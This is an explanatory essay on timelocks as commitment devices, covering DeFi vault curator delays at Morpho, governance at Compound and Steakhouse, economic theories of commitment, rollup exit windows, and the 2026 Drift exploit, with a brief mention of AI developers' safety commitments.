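# Timelocks as a Commitment Device: From DeFi Vaults to AI Deployment Changes

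## How a timelock governs changes to a DeFi vault

A timelock is a rule in blockchain software that makes a proposed change wait in public before it can take effect. Timelocks are common in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where people lend, trade and invest through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker. Somebody still controls the settings of those programs, and a timelock prevents that person from changing the terms without warning. A timelock is a kind of commitment device, an arrangement by which a person or organisation restricts its own later choices or attaches penalties to some of them. Developers of AI models are in a somewhat similar position to whoever controls a DeFi program, since they too can alter a running service that other people depend on. Whether a public delay could bind them as well depends largely on how the DeFi version works in detail.

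### Vaults and the people who run them

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized, so that anyone can read it and no single operator can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. It can hold money, and it runs its code whenever someone sends it an instruction from an address, which is much like an account number. Several people can share one address through a multisig, which sends an instruction only after enough of them have signed, such as three out of five.

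A vault is a smart contract that pools deposits and lends or invests them within set limits. Depositors receive shares in return. Mancino and Pennella (2026) give the usual conversion rule in *A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults*. A depositor who redeems s shares gets back s × A/S, where A is the vault's total assets and S is the number of shares in existence. Someone with 1% of the shares has a claim on 1% of the pool and bears 1% of its losses.

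The size of those losses depends mostly on the curator, the person or firm that sets a vault's limits and proposes changes to them. At Morpho, a major DeFi lending protocol, the curator chooses which markets the vault may lend in and how much may go into each, according to Morpho's *Curator*. An owner appoints the curator, and an allocator moves the money from day to day within the curator's limits. A guardian, called the Sentinel in Morpho's second version, can cancel a change during the wait.

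A bad curator can harm depositors without having the right to withdraw their money. Steakhouse Financial, itself a curator, warns in *Vault Setup and Controls* that dishonest curators "could add malicious markets and extract depositor capital". For example, a curator might accept a worthless token as collateral so that an accomplice can borrow against it and never repay. A few firms control most of the money at stake. Zbandut and Goldstein (2025), in *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit*, counted about $7.27 billion under the curators they analysed, with Gauntlet and Steakhouse together managing about 45% of it.

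### Submit, wait, execute

According to Morpho's *Timelock*, the curator of a Morpho vault submits a protected change, the contract enforces a delay, and any address may then execute the change. In version 1 vaults, the owner can also submit changes.

When a curator submits a change, the contract stores the complete instruction (the function to call and every value that goes with it) along with the earliest time it may run, according to a walk-through of the version 2 code on Mintlify, a host for software documentation. The contract also writes the same contents to a public log. The change takes effect only if someone sends exactly the same instruction again, so a curator who submits a limit of 10 million and later prefers 12 million has to submit the new figure and restart the wait.

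The contract does not test the instruction at this stage, so a pending change may be invalid or contradict another one in the queue. Depositors have to check for pending changes themselves. They can use a blockchain explorer (a website for inspecting the ledger) or Morpho's own app to read exactly what would run, but the contract does not require the curator to give reasons, so they have to work out for themselves why the curator wants the change.

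In version 2, the curator or any sentinel can revoke the change at any time before execution, even after the delay has run out, because the code only checks whether the change is still pending. In version 1, the owner and the guardian could revoke pending changes, and the curator could withdraw its own pending changes to market limits (Morpho, 2023).

Because anyone can execute a change once its delay has passed, a curator who has second thoughts must revoke it to prevent that. The version 2 code also sets no expiry date for such a change. It can sit in the queue for months and then take effect as soon as someone executes it, so a new depositor needs to check for old pending changes as well as recent ones.

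### What protects the delay itself

A seven-day delay would offer little protection if the curator could cut it to zero one day and change everything the next. Morpho's two versions prevent this in different ways.

In version 1, a single delay covers every protected action. After setup, Morpho requires the delay to stay between 1 day and 2 weeks. The owner can raise it immediately but can lower it only after waiting out the current delay. According to Morpho's older documentation, the delay in the first release had to be at least 24 hours from the start. Release 1.1 lets a vault start with no delay so its owner can set it up quickly. Morpho says the owner of a version 1.1 vault can also change some settings without waiting, including the performance fee, which can take up to half of the interest.

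Version 2 gives each function its own delay. A curator can put seven days on new adapters (the contracts that connect a vault to outside lending markets) and one day on routine appointments. Shortening a function's delay is itself subject to that function's current delay. If the curator submits a cut in the adapter delay from seven days to one, the cut takes effect on day 7, and a new adapter submitted then becomes executable on day 8. The same adapter submitted on day 0 would have been executable on day 7. Shortening the delay therefore speeds up only later changes, and depositors can see the cut before it takes effect.

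Raising a delay takes longer than in version 1 because the power to raise it now has its own delay. The extra wait makes sense because, as Mintlify warns, an extremely long delay can permanently disable a function. Changes already in the queue keep their original dates even if the delay is raised. Morpho's overview of version 2 gives a permitted range of zero to three weeks, but the function that raises delays, as Mintlify reproduces it, has no upper limit.

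A curator can also permanently give up a power, which Morpho calls abdication. Abdication goes through the submit, wait and execute steps, after which the contract rejects every call to the corresponding function, including those already pending. Morpho's *Abdicate Gates* shows the procedure for gates, which are optional contracts that control who may hold shares or receive withdrawn money. Once the curator has given up the power to set gates, it can never use a new one to lock depositors in, and anyone can confirm this by querying the vault. Morpho's *Checklist to Validate Vault V2 Configuration* recommends the same step for the registry of approved adapters. This permanently ties the vault to Morpho's official list, which Morpho's governance continues to maintain.

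The timelock works only because Morpho makes its vault contracts immutable. If an owner could replace the code, they could remove the delay too.

The weak point is that Version 2 delays default to zero, so a curator who never raises them can submit a change and execute it immediately. Morpho's checklist puts "harden the vault's timelocks" near the end of setup, after the curator has configured everything else, but the contract does not enforce that step. Outside the contract, Morpho's listing policy adds some pressure by keeping vaults out of its own app unless they meet minimum delays on sensitive functions or have given those functions up. Morpho's advice to curators gives the minimum for inclusion as 72 hours. Steakhouse describes a three-day minimum as "protocol-enforced", which overstates it, because a vault that fails to meet the policy is excluded from Morpho's app but otherwise operates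 as before.

Even a listed type of setup can leave many details unspecified. The table compares the delays Mintlify suggests with those Morpho's curator app showed in August 2026 for a version 2 vault named Paypal USD Main.

| Change | Suggested delay | Paypal USD Main |
|---|---|---|
| Add an adapter | 7–14 days | 3 days |
| Change the adapter registry | 7–14 days | Given up for good |
| Raise an absolute limit on a market | 3–7 days | 3 days |
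| Change the fees | 3–7 days | None |
| Appoint an allocator | 1–3 days | None |

The fee row stands out because this vault's curator could raise both fees to their maximum without notice. Version 2 allows a performance fee of up to 50% of the yield and a management fee of up to 5% of total assets a year. Saying that the vault has a timelock is therefore incomplete without a list of the functions it covers.

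Some actions skip the wait because they reduce risk and a delay would only hurt depositors. The curator or a sentinel can lower a limit immediately, and a sentinel can also move money out of a market back into the vault's idle balance. A sentinel cannot add adapters, raise limits or change fees, according to Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App*, so someone who stole a sentinel's key could obstruct the vault but not expose it to anything new. Removing an adapter does have to wait, even though it may sound protective. In version 1, the comparable step is the forced removal of a broken market, which writes off whatever the vault still has there.

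Other immediate powers are harder to justify as protection. According to Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*, a version 2 owner can replace the curator, and add or remove sentinels, with no delay. Version 2 is weaker here than version 1, in which replacing a guardian required a delay and the sitting guardian could veto the change. A version 2 owner who expects a sentinel to block something can remove the sentinel first.

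### A riskier collateral, day by day

A hypothetical version 2 vault has $100 million in assets, 80 million shares and a seven-day delay on raising limits. Its curator decides to accept a thinly traded token as collateral. Morpho's instructions for listing a market call for up to four submissions, which set an absolute and a relative limit for both the token and the specific market. At noon on 1 March, the curator submits all four, proposing limits of $10 million and 10% of the vault for the token and the same for the market. The contract records noon on 8 March as the earliest execution time for all four.

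On 2 March, day 1, a depositor with 40,000 shares opens the app, reads the pending limits and decides she does not like the new token. On 4 March, day 3, she redeems her shares for 40,000 × 100/80, or $50,000, before any of her money has backed a loan against the token. The vault pays her from idle cash or, if that runs short, from a market the allocator has chosen for its easy withdrawals. If both are empty, she can still leave by taking over a direct position in one of the vault's underlying markets, at a penalty of up to 2%. If her withdrawal had taken two days to complete, her exit window would have been five days instead of seven.

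From noon on 8 March, day 7, any address may execute the four changes. The new limits let the allocator start lending against the token right away, but do not move money by themselves. Depositors who stayed now carry the risk, whether they considered and accepted it or were away and missed the changes.

### Who decides before the clock starts

In this example, the curator decided in private before the delay began, and depositors learned of the decision on 1 March. Older DeFi protocols often work differently, but people tend to confuse the two processes because both end in a timelock.

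Compound, a lending protocol, is the standard case. Holders of its COMP token govern it, with votes in proportion to their tokens. According to Compound's documentation, anyone backed by at least 25,000 COMP can make a proposal, which then spends two days in review and three days in a vote. It passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. It then enters the timelock for two more days, after which any address can execute it. The proposal has been public for five days and could already have failed by the time the delay starts, so the timelock's role is to give the losing side time to leave the protocol.

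Token votes have well-known defects. Mancino and Pennella list slowness, voter apathy and the risk that a faction captures the process, and token holders may not be the people whose deposits are at risk. Citing earlier research, Zbandut and Goldstein report that Aave, another protocol run by token vote, changed key risk settings only 13 times in the first two years of its second version, despite large market swings. This rigidity is a good part of the case for curators, since a firm that watches the markets all day can react within the week.

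With a curator, though, the deliberation is private. Steakhouse requires five keyholders to sign any owner-level action and has an internal process for checking it, but outsiders see only the resulting submission. Having a guardian does not necessarily make the process more open. In the vaults that Yearn curates, a multisig of Yearn staff acts as owner, a second Yearn multisig acts as guardian, and the delay is 72 hours. This arrangement guards against a stolen key or a rogue team but does little for a depositor who disagrees with Yearn.

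Some recent designs combine features of the two arrangements. In December 2025 chvax.eth, in *Adopt Optimistic Governance for Market Parameter Updates*, proposed that Compound hand routine changes on three networks to a council of five organisations. Three of them could approve a change, token holders would have three days to block it with 400,000 votes, and a one-day timelock would follow. In Stake DAO's process, described in *About the Lending Market Adjustment Proposal (LMAP) category*, token holders instead vote on changes to Morpho vaults while the three-day timelock is already running. If the vote fails, someone must cancel the pending change before it executes.

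Steakhouse's guardian arrangement is the most developed mixture of private decisions and depositor control. Like any curator, the firm decides privately what to propose, but depositors hold the guardian role and can vote to cancel a proposal.

Steakhouse Financial's *Steakhouse USDC MetaMorpho Vault SAFU* describes a drill on an early vault. The firm submitted a hostile change, the removal of the guardian, and asked depositors to stop it. The veto passed with votes worth 50,000 vault tokens, above the required 10,000, but all of them came from one holder. The veto was also too slow, a problem the report does not discuss at length. The vote took a day and a challenge period took another, while the vault's delay was only one day, so a real attacker could have executed the change before the veto arrived. Steakhouse raised the delay to seven days afterwards.

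It then moved the vote fully onto the blockchain, using software from a company called Aragon, and made the voting rules permanent. Steakhouse Financial's *Steakhouse MetaMorpho Vaults are upgrading their guardian setups to fully trustless* explains that if voters could amend the rules, an attacker might lengthen the voting period to 14 days, and no veto could then finish within a seven-day delay. The threshold for a veto is deliberately low, so that one alert depositor with a moderate holding can protect everybody. It may have to be low, because depositors in this design first had to convert their shares into a special voting token, and the settings page of Aragon's *steakUSDC Guardian DAO* shows only 15,001 such tokens, with 10,000 needed to start a vote. At most one holder could have started a vote without converting more shares. For version 2 vaults, Aragon's *Guardians V2* drops the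 conversion and lets depositors lock their ordinary shares when there is a vote.

Steakhouse Financial's *Supervisor v2*, the latest safeguard, addresses the risk that an owner will remove a troublesome sentinel. The contract takes over a vault's owner and sentinel roles and cannot remove itself as sentinel. Transferring the vault to a new owner or removing a guardian requires a delay that nobody can shorten, and the guardian can veto either action. The guardian can also veto the curator's pending changes. Steakhouse can still replace the curator immediately, but the new curator's proposals face the same delay and veto. The guardian cannot veto changes made through functions with a zero delay, because those changes are never pending.

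Steakhouse Financial's *Launching Supervisor v2 and Migration Plan* explains that a seven-day delay alone did not seem enough because a depositor who checks an account once a month can miss it entirely. The firm calls itself the only large curator whose depositors and outside guardians can veto its changes. However, Aragon lists MEV Capital, Re7 Labs and Hyperithm as users of its earlier guardian system, and Steakhouse's partnership vaults may follow other rules.

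A depositor veto still differs from a token vote when turnout is low. A Compound proposal fails if it gets too few votes, while a Steakhouse change goes through unless enough depositors vote against it.

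## When a waiting period counts as a commitment

A curator who sets a seven-day delay gives up the freedom to react quickly, and the vault contract pays nothing in return. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might still choose to do this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that a negotiator can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

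In his example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. If he says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

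The bet fails if the seller never learns of it, because the buyer has then given up flexibility for nothing. It can also fail if the seller can easily reach the third party and offer a modest sum to have the buyer released. Schelling reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalled thinking of it as "the idea of commitment".

Kydland and Prescott (1977) applied similar reasoning to governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They described what economists now call time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when announced stops being best once people have acted on it. A government may prefer that nobody builds on a flood plain, and say it will not pay for dams there. Once the houses exist, though, building the dams is the better choice, and people who foresee this build the houses. The government's judgement is sound at every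 step, yet it gets an outcome it did not want, which only a law against building there would have prevented.

Curators face a version of this problem. Cautious limits attract deposits, but once the money arrives, a riskier market may bring in more fees. Depositors who expect the switch will stay away, so a curator who intends to remain cautious benefits from being unable to switch quickly. Kydland and Prescott suggested a delay as a remedy. Congress could pass tax and monetary policy rules that take effect only after two years, which they thought "would make discretionary policy all but impossible".

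The social theorist Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own future weakness, such as Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. His *Explaining Social Behavior* lists five ways to do this: remove the tempting option, attach a penalty to it, reward the alternative, impose a delay, or avoid whatever triggers the temptation. A drinker could impose a delay by keeping liquor in a safe with a timer.

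These writers define commitment differently. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices more expensive, perhaps infinitely so. They require that its main aim be to help the person keep to a plan they might otherwise abandon, and that it have no strategic purpose towards others. A timelock that a curator adopts to win depositors' trust would not meet that definition, and neither would Schelling's bet. Sánchez-Cuenca, a political scientist, finds that in the common uses of the term, people either restrict their own discretion or impose costs on some of their choices. That broader sense fits timelocks better. Bryan and colleagues also distinguish hard commitments, which carry real economic penalties, from soft ones, whose penalties are mainly psychological, and this distinction is useful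 under either definition.

Self-binding is also less clear when an organisation does it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely gives up his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds the remark too stark but close to the truth. A vault owner who sets a delay also binds curators it has not yet appointed, and a legislature can force a company to wait. People who rely on a delay have more reason to care whether it will hold than who imposed it.

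### What a timelock promises

A curator who accepts a timelock promises only to give a certain amount of notice before any covered change. The promise does not limit what the change can be, so even a proposal to lend the whole vault against a worthless token can go ahead if nobody cancels it.

In the model in *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (Clymo and Lanteri, 2019), each government inherits policies that its predecessors have fixed for the next L periods, and can choose only the policy that will apply after that. A vault with a seven-day delay works in much the same way. When nothing is pending, depositors know the covered terms for the next seven days but no further. At noon on 1 March, they know the terms until noon on 8 March. A day later, if there is still nothing pending, they know them until noon on 9 March.

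Such short promises can still be valuable. In Clymo and Lanteri's calibrated model of taxes and public spending, one year of commitment recovers about a third of the welfare lost without any commitment, and three years recover about two thirds. Those figures depend on how households invest in the model, so a curator cannot use them to choose a number of days. Clymo and Lanteri also show, more generally, that a limited commitment can work as well as a permanent one if it covers all the future policies that affect people's present decisions, and this result carries over better. In one version of the model, the government only has to commit for as long as its longest-dated debt.

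For a depositor, the corresponding period is roughly the time she needs to notice a change and withdraw her money. If she can do both in three days, a seven-day delay gives her most of the benefit of a permanent promise, since she can leave before any new terms apply to her. If her money is locked up for 30 days, a change made with seven days' notice takes effect before she can withdraw.

Longer delays also have drawbacks. Laibson (2015) models people who procrastinate and finds that the downsides of commitment frequently outweigh the benefits they see in it. John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that people often choose the wrong commitment contract, which can leave them worse off. Both papers study individuals with self-control problems, so their findings apply only loosely to firms, but a firm can also misjudge how soon it will need to act.

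### Arrangements that resemble a timelock

A streaming service emails its subscribers on 1 June to say that its price will rise on 1 July. This is a bare notice, because the company still controls its billing system. If it starts charging the new price on 10 June, the payments go through and subscribers have to complain or sue afterwards. Under a timelock, the early charge would fail. A contract or the fear of bad publicity may still deter the company from breaking its notice, but any penalty comes after the breach.

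Like timelocks, cooling-off periods impose a wait, but they protect people from their own haste. Elster mentions laws that give shoppers three days or a week to cancel purchases they made in a moment of enthusiasm. This protection works even if nobody but the shopper knows about the purchase. A timelock protects people who had no part in the decision, and it does little for them unless they can see the pending change.

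An if-then commitment is a promise to act if a danger threshold is crossed. For example, an AI developer might promise that if tests show a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, it will not release the model without further safeguards. Such a promise doesn't limit how quickly the developer may rewrite it. The developer could add a timelock, which would slow the rewriting without restricting what the new promise says. In the foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister recommends if-then commitments. The report says that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models. It adds that most such efforts remain voluntary.

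If everyone ignores a change in a timelock, it becomes executable, so anyone who objects has to act to stop it. A licence has the opposite default. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, even if the application has been waiting for years.

Cryptographic commitments are less like timelocks than their name suggests. A bidder in an auction can publish a hash of her bid, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if she changed the bid, and reveal the bid after the auction closes. Her rivals can then check that she did not change it, but they could not read it while the auction was open, so they had no chance to respond.

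### Five conditions for a binding delay

Five conditions follow from these arguments and from how Morpho's vaults work. They are an analysis, not an established standard.

1. Fixed content: the proposer publishes the exact change, and that change is what later runs.
2. Public dates: anyone can see when the wait starts and when it ends.
3. No other route: the proposer cannot get the same effect in a way that skips the wait.
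4. No quick shortening: nobody can cut the delay faster than the delay itself.
5. Someone able to act in time: at least one person affected by the change can respond before the wait ends.

Fixed content matters because people decide whether to stay based on what they read. If a curator could announce a limit of $10 million and then execute one of $100 million, depositors who stayed would have accepted a different change from the one that took effect. A vague announcement causes a milder version of this problem, since "an adjustment to risk settings" could describe either limit. Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules to be simple and easy to understand for a similar reason, so that everyone would notice when a policymaker departed from them.

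Without public dates, a proposer could say on day 2 that seven days had passed, and nobody could prove otherwise. Depositors also need the end date to judge whether they can wait until after the weekend to decide. Schelling similarly argues that a negotiator who stakes his reputation on an offer needs both the offer and the final outcome to be public, because he can retreat unnoticed if either is secret. Pending changes in a Morpho version 2 vault never expire, so depositors there have to treat the end date as the earliest time the new terms might apply.

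If people can get around a delay by another route, the delay mostly changes which route they take. The timed liquor safe does little for a drinker with a second bottle in the kitchen. Missouri's self-exclusion programme for compulsive gamblers, another of Elster's examples, bans them for life from the state's casino riverboats and denies them any winnings if they get aboard. But the ban he describes covers only Missouri's boats. Morpho closes one route around its delays by making its vault contracts immutable.

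Emergency powers are the hardest exception to judge. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations", so somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. Elster tells how the poet Samuel Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops. When the man blocked his way, Coleridge said that "a shocking emergency" had arisen and threatened to sue him for assault. An emergency power is safer if it permits only actions that reduce the risk to the people affected, such as a sentinel's power to lower a limit, or if somebody other than the proposer has to declare the emergency.

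Some arithmetic explains the condition on shortening. Suppose ordinary changes take D days, and the owner can cut that delay to a new length, N, after waiting S days. The owner can either wait out the full delay or cut it first and then make the change, so the earliest a change can take effect is the smaller of:

D and S + N

If D is seven days but the owner can cut the delay to zero with one day's notice, the vault effectively has a one-day delay. If S is at least as long as D, as in Morpho's rule, the owner can't make a change sooner by cutting the delay first. But once the cut takes effect, further changes may come with little notice, so a cautious depositor has to treat a pending cut as seriously as the worst change it would allow.

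Elster describes a cocaine addiction clinic in Denver that protected its delay in this way. Doctors in treatment could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licences, which the clinic would send if they tested positive. A doctor could ask to withdraw, but got the letter back only after two weeks, and anyone who dropped the request and later renewed it had to wait the full two weeks again. Many asked to withdraw, but none went through with it. A craving can pass within two weeks but a financial motive usually does not, so a vault curator's delay has to work mainly by giving other people time.

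The people a delay is meant to protect need to be able to act before it ends. If a vault has a seven-day delay and a nine-day withdrawal queue, depositors can't leave before a change takes effect. They might still be safe if a guardian can cancel the change, but their safety then depends on whether the guardian does so. Elster cites a Norwegian law that lets people commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks of psychiatric treatment. He thinks it does not work because doctors have the right to hold the patient but no duty to do so, and suggests that patients would need to be able to sue a hospital that released them early at their own request. A guardian who can cancel a harmful change but faces no consequences for ignoring it is like those doctors. A proposer might also pay a guardian to let the change through, much as the seller in Schelling's example might pay a third party to release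 the buyer from a bet. Schelling noted that such a deal would be much harder to arrange if the buyer made the bet with many people, which is a reason to give many depositors the power to object.

### When a delay deters, and when it diverts

A small model shows why the conditions depend on one another. The numbers are invented for illustration. A change is worth G to its proposer. Depositors or a guardian block it with probability p, and a failed attempt costs the proposer L in lost reputation and withdrawn deposits. On average, proposing the change is worth:

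(1 − p) × G − p × L

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the proposer goes ahead only if p, the chance of being blocked, is below G/(G + L). With G = 100 and L = 20, the threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. If L, the loss from a failed attempt, rises to 300, the threshold falls to 100/400, or 0.25. A delay can therefore deter a proposer even when objectors usually fail, if that loss is large enough. When the loss is close to zero, the proposer has little reason to stop trying.

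Suppose the proposer can also use a secret route that skips the wait. Others detect and reverse a secret change half the time, and the proposer then incurs a penalty of 50. The secret route therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50, or 25. The table compares it with the public route, keeping L at 20.

| Chance of being blocked in public | Value of the public route | Choice without a secret route | Choice with a secret route |
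|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | Propose publicly | Propose publicly |
| 0.7 | 16 | Propose publicly | Act secretly |
| 0.9 | −8 | Drop the change | Act secretly |

In the bottom row, the public route is worth minus 8, so the delay would have stopped the change if there had been no way around it. With the secret route open, the proposer makes the change in secret. The middle row is arguably worse, because without the secret route the proposer would have accepted a 70% chance of defeat and made the proposal publicly, where depositors could see it. In this example, the secret route is more attractive whenever the chance of being blocked in public is above 62.5%. Strengthening the guardian without closing the secret route can therefore make the vault less transparent.

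To make the secret route worthless, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to 100 at the same detection rate, or others would have to catch two out of three secret changes at the same penalty.

The model's G measures only what the change is worth to the proposer, so a change that would help depositors and one that would rob them can have the same G. The delay separates them only if people block harmful changes more often than good ones, which depends on how well they understand what they read. The model also leaves out the cost of waiting, which can be large when markets are moving quickly.

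### A delay its owner can cancel, and one that nobody watches

A seven-day delay does not bind a vault owner who can set it to zero at once. Elster gives a similar example. Mao Zedong told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted, Mao said yes, and the invitation went out. Elster concludes that whoever enforces a restraint has to be independent of the person being restrained.

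The owner's delay clearly fails the condition on quick shortening, but it may still be a soft commitment if using the switch is embarrassing. Charles de Gaulle told all his friends that he was giving up smoking so that a relapse would be more embarrassing. Suppose depositors can see the owner use the switch, and doing so brings a loss of reputation equivalent to 20. The owner won't use it for a change worth 10, but will for a change worth 100, because that still leaves a gain of 80. The delay would therefore hold only for minor matters and fail when the stakes were highest. If the owner can use the switch without anyone noticing, the delay is no commitment to depositors at all.

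A delay that nobody watches can fully meet the first four conditions. It is also a commitment device in the broad sense, since the owner cannot make the change sooner. A timed liquor safe also works when nobody is watching, but it protects its owner. In the model, an unwatched delay has p = 0, so a change worth 100 to the proposer is still worth 100 however long the wait. Depositors only get the old terms for a few more days.

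A proposer can rarely be sure that nobody is watching, and a few alert people can be enough if each can stop the change. Suppose 100 depositors each have an independent 2% chance of noticing a harmful proposal in time. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is just above the 83% needed to deter the proposer when a failed attempt costs 20. If depositors can only withdraw their own money, about two would get out, and the change would go ahead for the other 98.

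## What on-chain delays have prevented and what they have made worse

Depositors who notice a harmful change in time still need part of the delay to withdraw their money. The exit window is the delay minus the time a withdrawal takes. Much of the evidence about exit windows comes from layer-2 networks, which run on top of Ethereum and process transactions for lower fees. Most are rollups, which bundle many transactions and post a compressed record of them to Ethereum. Users' money stays in a contract on Ethereum, and whoever can replace that contract's code can block withdrawals or take the money. A bad upgrade to a rollup can therefore hurt users at least as much as a bad new market in a vault.

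### How much of a delay users can use

L2BEAT, a website that rates these networks, calculates the exit window by subtraction. In L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, it is the upgrade delay, D, minus the time users need to leave, E:

exit window = D − E

E depends on the kind of rollup. An optimistic rollup treats each posted record as correct unless someone challenges it, so withdrawals must wait out the challenge period, typically seven days. A validity rollup posts a mathematical proof with each record and needs no challenge period. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, estimates that users who have to leave a validity rollup without the operator's help wait hours to days.

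Suppose the operator of an optimistic rollup announces at noon on 1 March that new code will take over after a 10-day delay, at noon on 11 March. Withdrawals take seven days, so a user who wants her money out under the old code has to start by noon on 4 March. That gives her three days to notice the announcement and decide. If she starts on 5 March, her withdrawal comes due on 12 March, and the new code determines whether she gets paid.

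L2BEAT grades a window of at least 30 days green, one of 7 to 30 days yellow, and anything shorter red. The table applies those grades to some invented cases.

| Upgrade delay | Time to leave | Exit window | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | None | Red |
| 10 days | 7 days | 3 days | Red |
| 10 days | 1 day | 9 days | Yellow |
| 14 days | 7 days | 7 days | Yellow |
| 37 days | 7 days | 30 days | Green |

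L2BEAT counts a rollup as having an exit window only if users can withdraw even when its operators stop working or refuse to help. Otherwise, an operator could ignore every withdrawal request until the upgrade took effect.

The same numbers appear in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which rates how far a rollup has moved from control by a few people to control by code. At Stage 1, upgrades from outside the rollup's Security Council must give users a 7-day exit window. The council is an emergency committee of at least eight members that needs 75% agreement to act. At Stage 2, users must have 30 days to exit before any unwanted upgrade, including one that token holders voted for. The council may skip this delay only to fix a bug that the contracts have detected, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

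A Stage 1 council can still upgrade without waiting, and L2BEAT adds a warning to the exit-window grade when that is possible. On Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup, 9 of the 12 council members can upgrade the network immediately, according to *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*. Users have to trust that no 9 members will act badly or lose control of their keys. L2BEAT's longer explainer, also called *The Stages Framework* (2025), argues that a team should give up control once its own members are a bigger risk than bugs in the code. Until then, users may be safer with a council that can fix a bug without waiting.

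Few networks came close to either standard in 2025. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) analysed L2BEAT's ratings of 129 projects as of July 2025. In 111 of them (86%), operators could upgrade the contracts instantly, which left users no exit window for ordinary upgrades. This figure counts all projects equally, whatever their size, so it doesn't measure the share of users' money at risk. In 65 of the 129 projects, only approved operators could post the records that withdrawals depend on, so a longer delay alone would not have given those users a reliable way out.

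Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 incidents from June 2022 to August 2025, and instant upgrades hardly feature in them. Nineteen involved halts, outages or poor performance in the systems that order transactions, and only four were exploits or security bugs. The researchers call the missing delay a latent hazard and rank it as a high priority because one malicious upgrade could do enormous damage. But malicious upgrades may be rare because most operators have too much to lose to rob their users. A list of incidents also can't show how many bad upgrades a delay has deterred, because it doesn't include upgrades that nobody proposed.

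The subtraction also assumes that withdrawing takes as long in a panic as on a quiet day. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) explains why it may take longer. If a vault has $100 million in deposits and has lent out $85 million, depositors can withdraw only $15 million before borrowers repay. Everyone reads the same ledger, so bad news can lead many depositors to withdraw at once.

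Some vaults also hold tokens that represent ether locked up with Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions. A vault may have to wait in a queue to turn those tokens back into ether at full value. The wait is the number of validators leaving divided by the number the network releases per period. Zbandut and Goldstein say it can exceed several weeks when 100,000 validators are in the queue, which is longer than any delay Morpho recommends. IPTF adds that a mass exit from a rollup raises Ethereum's fees and shuts out users who hold no ether on Ethereum to pay them. Because a dangerous pending change prompts many users to leave at once, it tends to shrink the exit window.

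### Drift, where the delay was zero

On 1 April 2026, an attacker stole most of the funds held on Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade futures with borrowed money. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million, taken in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. The first reports, such as Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (2026), gave slightly lower figures, and Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) later put the loss at $295.4 million.

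A council of five people controlled the exchange's settings, and any two could approve a change. The attacker tricked two members into signing approvals in advance, used those approvals to become the exchange's administrator, and borrowed real assets against a worthless token.

The council had a delay of zero that day, according to both BlockSec and the research firm Four Pillars (2026). Four Pillars describes how a single transaction supplied the second approval and carried out the handover. The length of the delay a week earlier is less clear. Drift moved its council to a new multisig on 27 March because the membership was changing. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) says this move eliminated an existing delay, and Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* also says Drift removed its timelock on 27 March.

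Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the Drift Exploit*, agrees and gives the old delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds more like an industry norm than a figure taken from Drift's own settings. Choudhury also repeats some of TRM's phrasing, so the two may not be independent. Trendflows' *A Six-Month Con, a Twelve-Minute Heist* cites Bitcoin.com News for the opposite view, that the delay was already zero and the new council kept it there, but then describes an earlier delay of 24 to 72 hours.

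None of these accounts shows the old council's delay setting, and neither Drift's recovery plan nor its 16 April update gives it. The delay was certainly zero during the attack. Most accounts say that Drift had removed it five days earlier, but they do not prove it.

If Drift did have a 72-hour delay, the condition against shortening it quickly would not have prevented the attack by itself. Under Morpho's rule, the council could have submitted the cut on 27 March, and the delay would have dropped to zero on 30 March, two days before the attack. The rule would have helped only if somebody had objected during those three days.

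BlockSec, TRM Labs and Nexus Mutual all argue that a delay would have given Drift a chance to spot the takeover and step in before the theft. Drift's response time supports this. According to Four Pillars, the attack began at 16:05 UTC and the team warned users about two hours later. Drift paused the exchange at 18:31. That was far too slow to stop a theft that took 12 minutes, but with a 24-hour delay the same reaction would have left more than 21 hours to spare.

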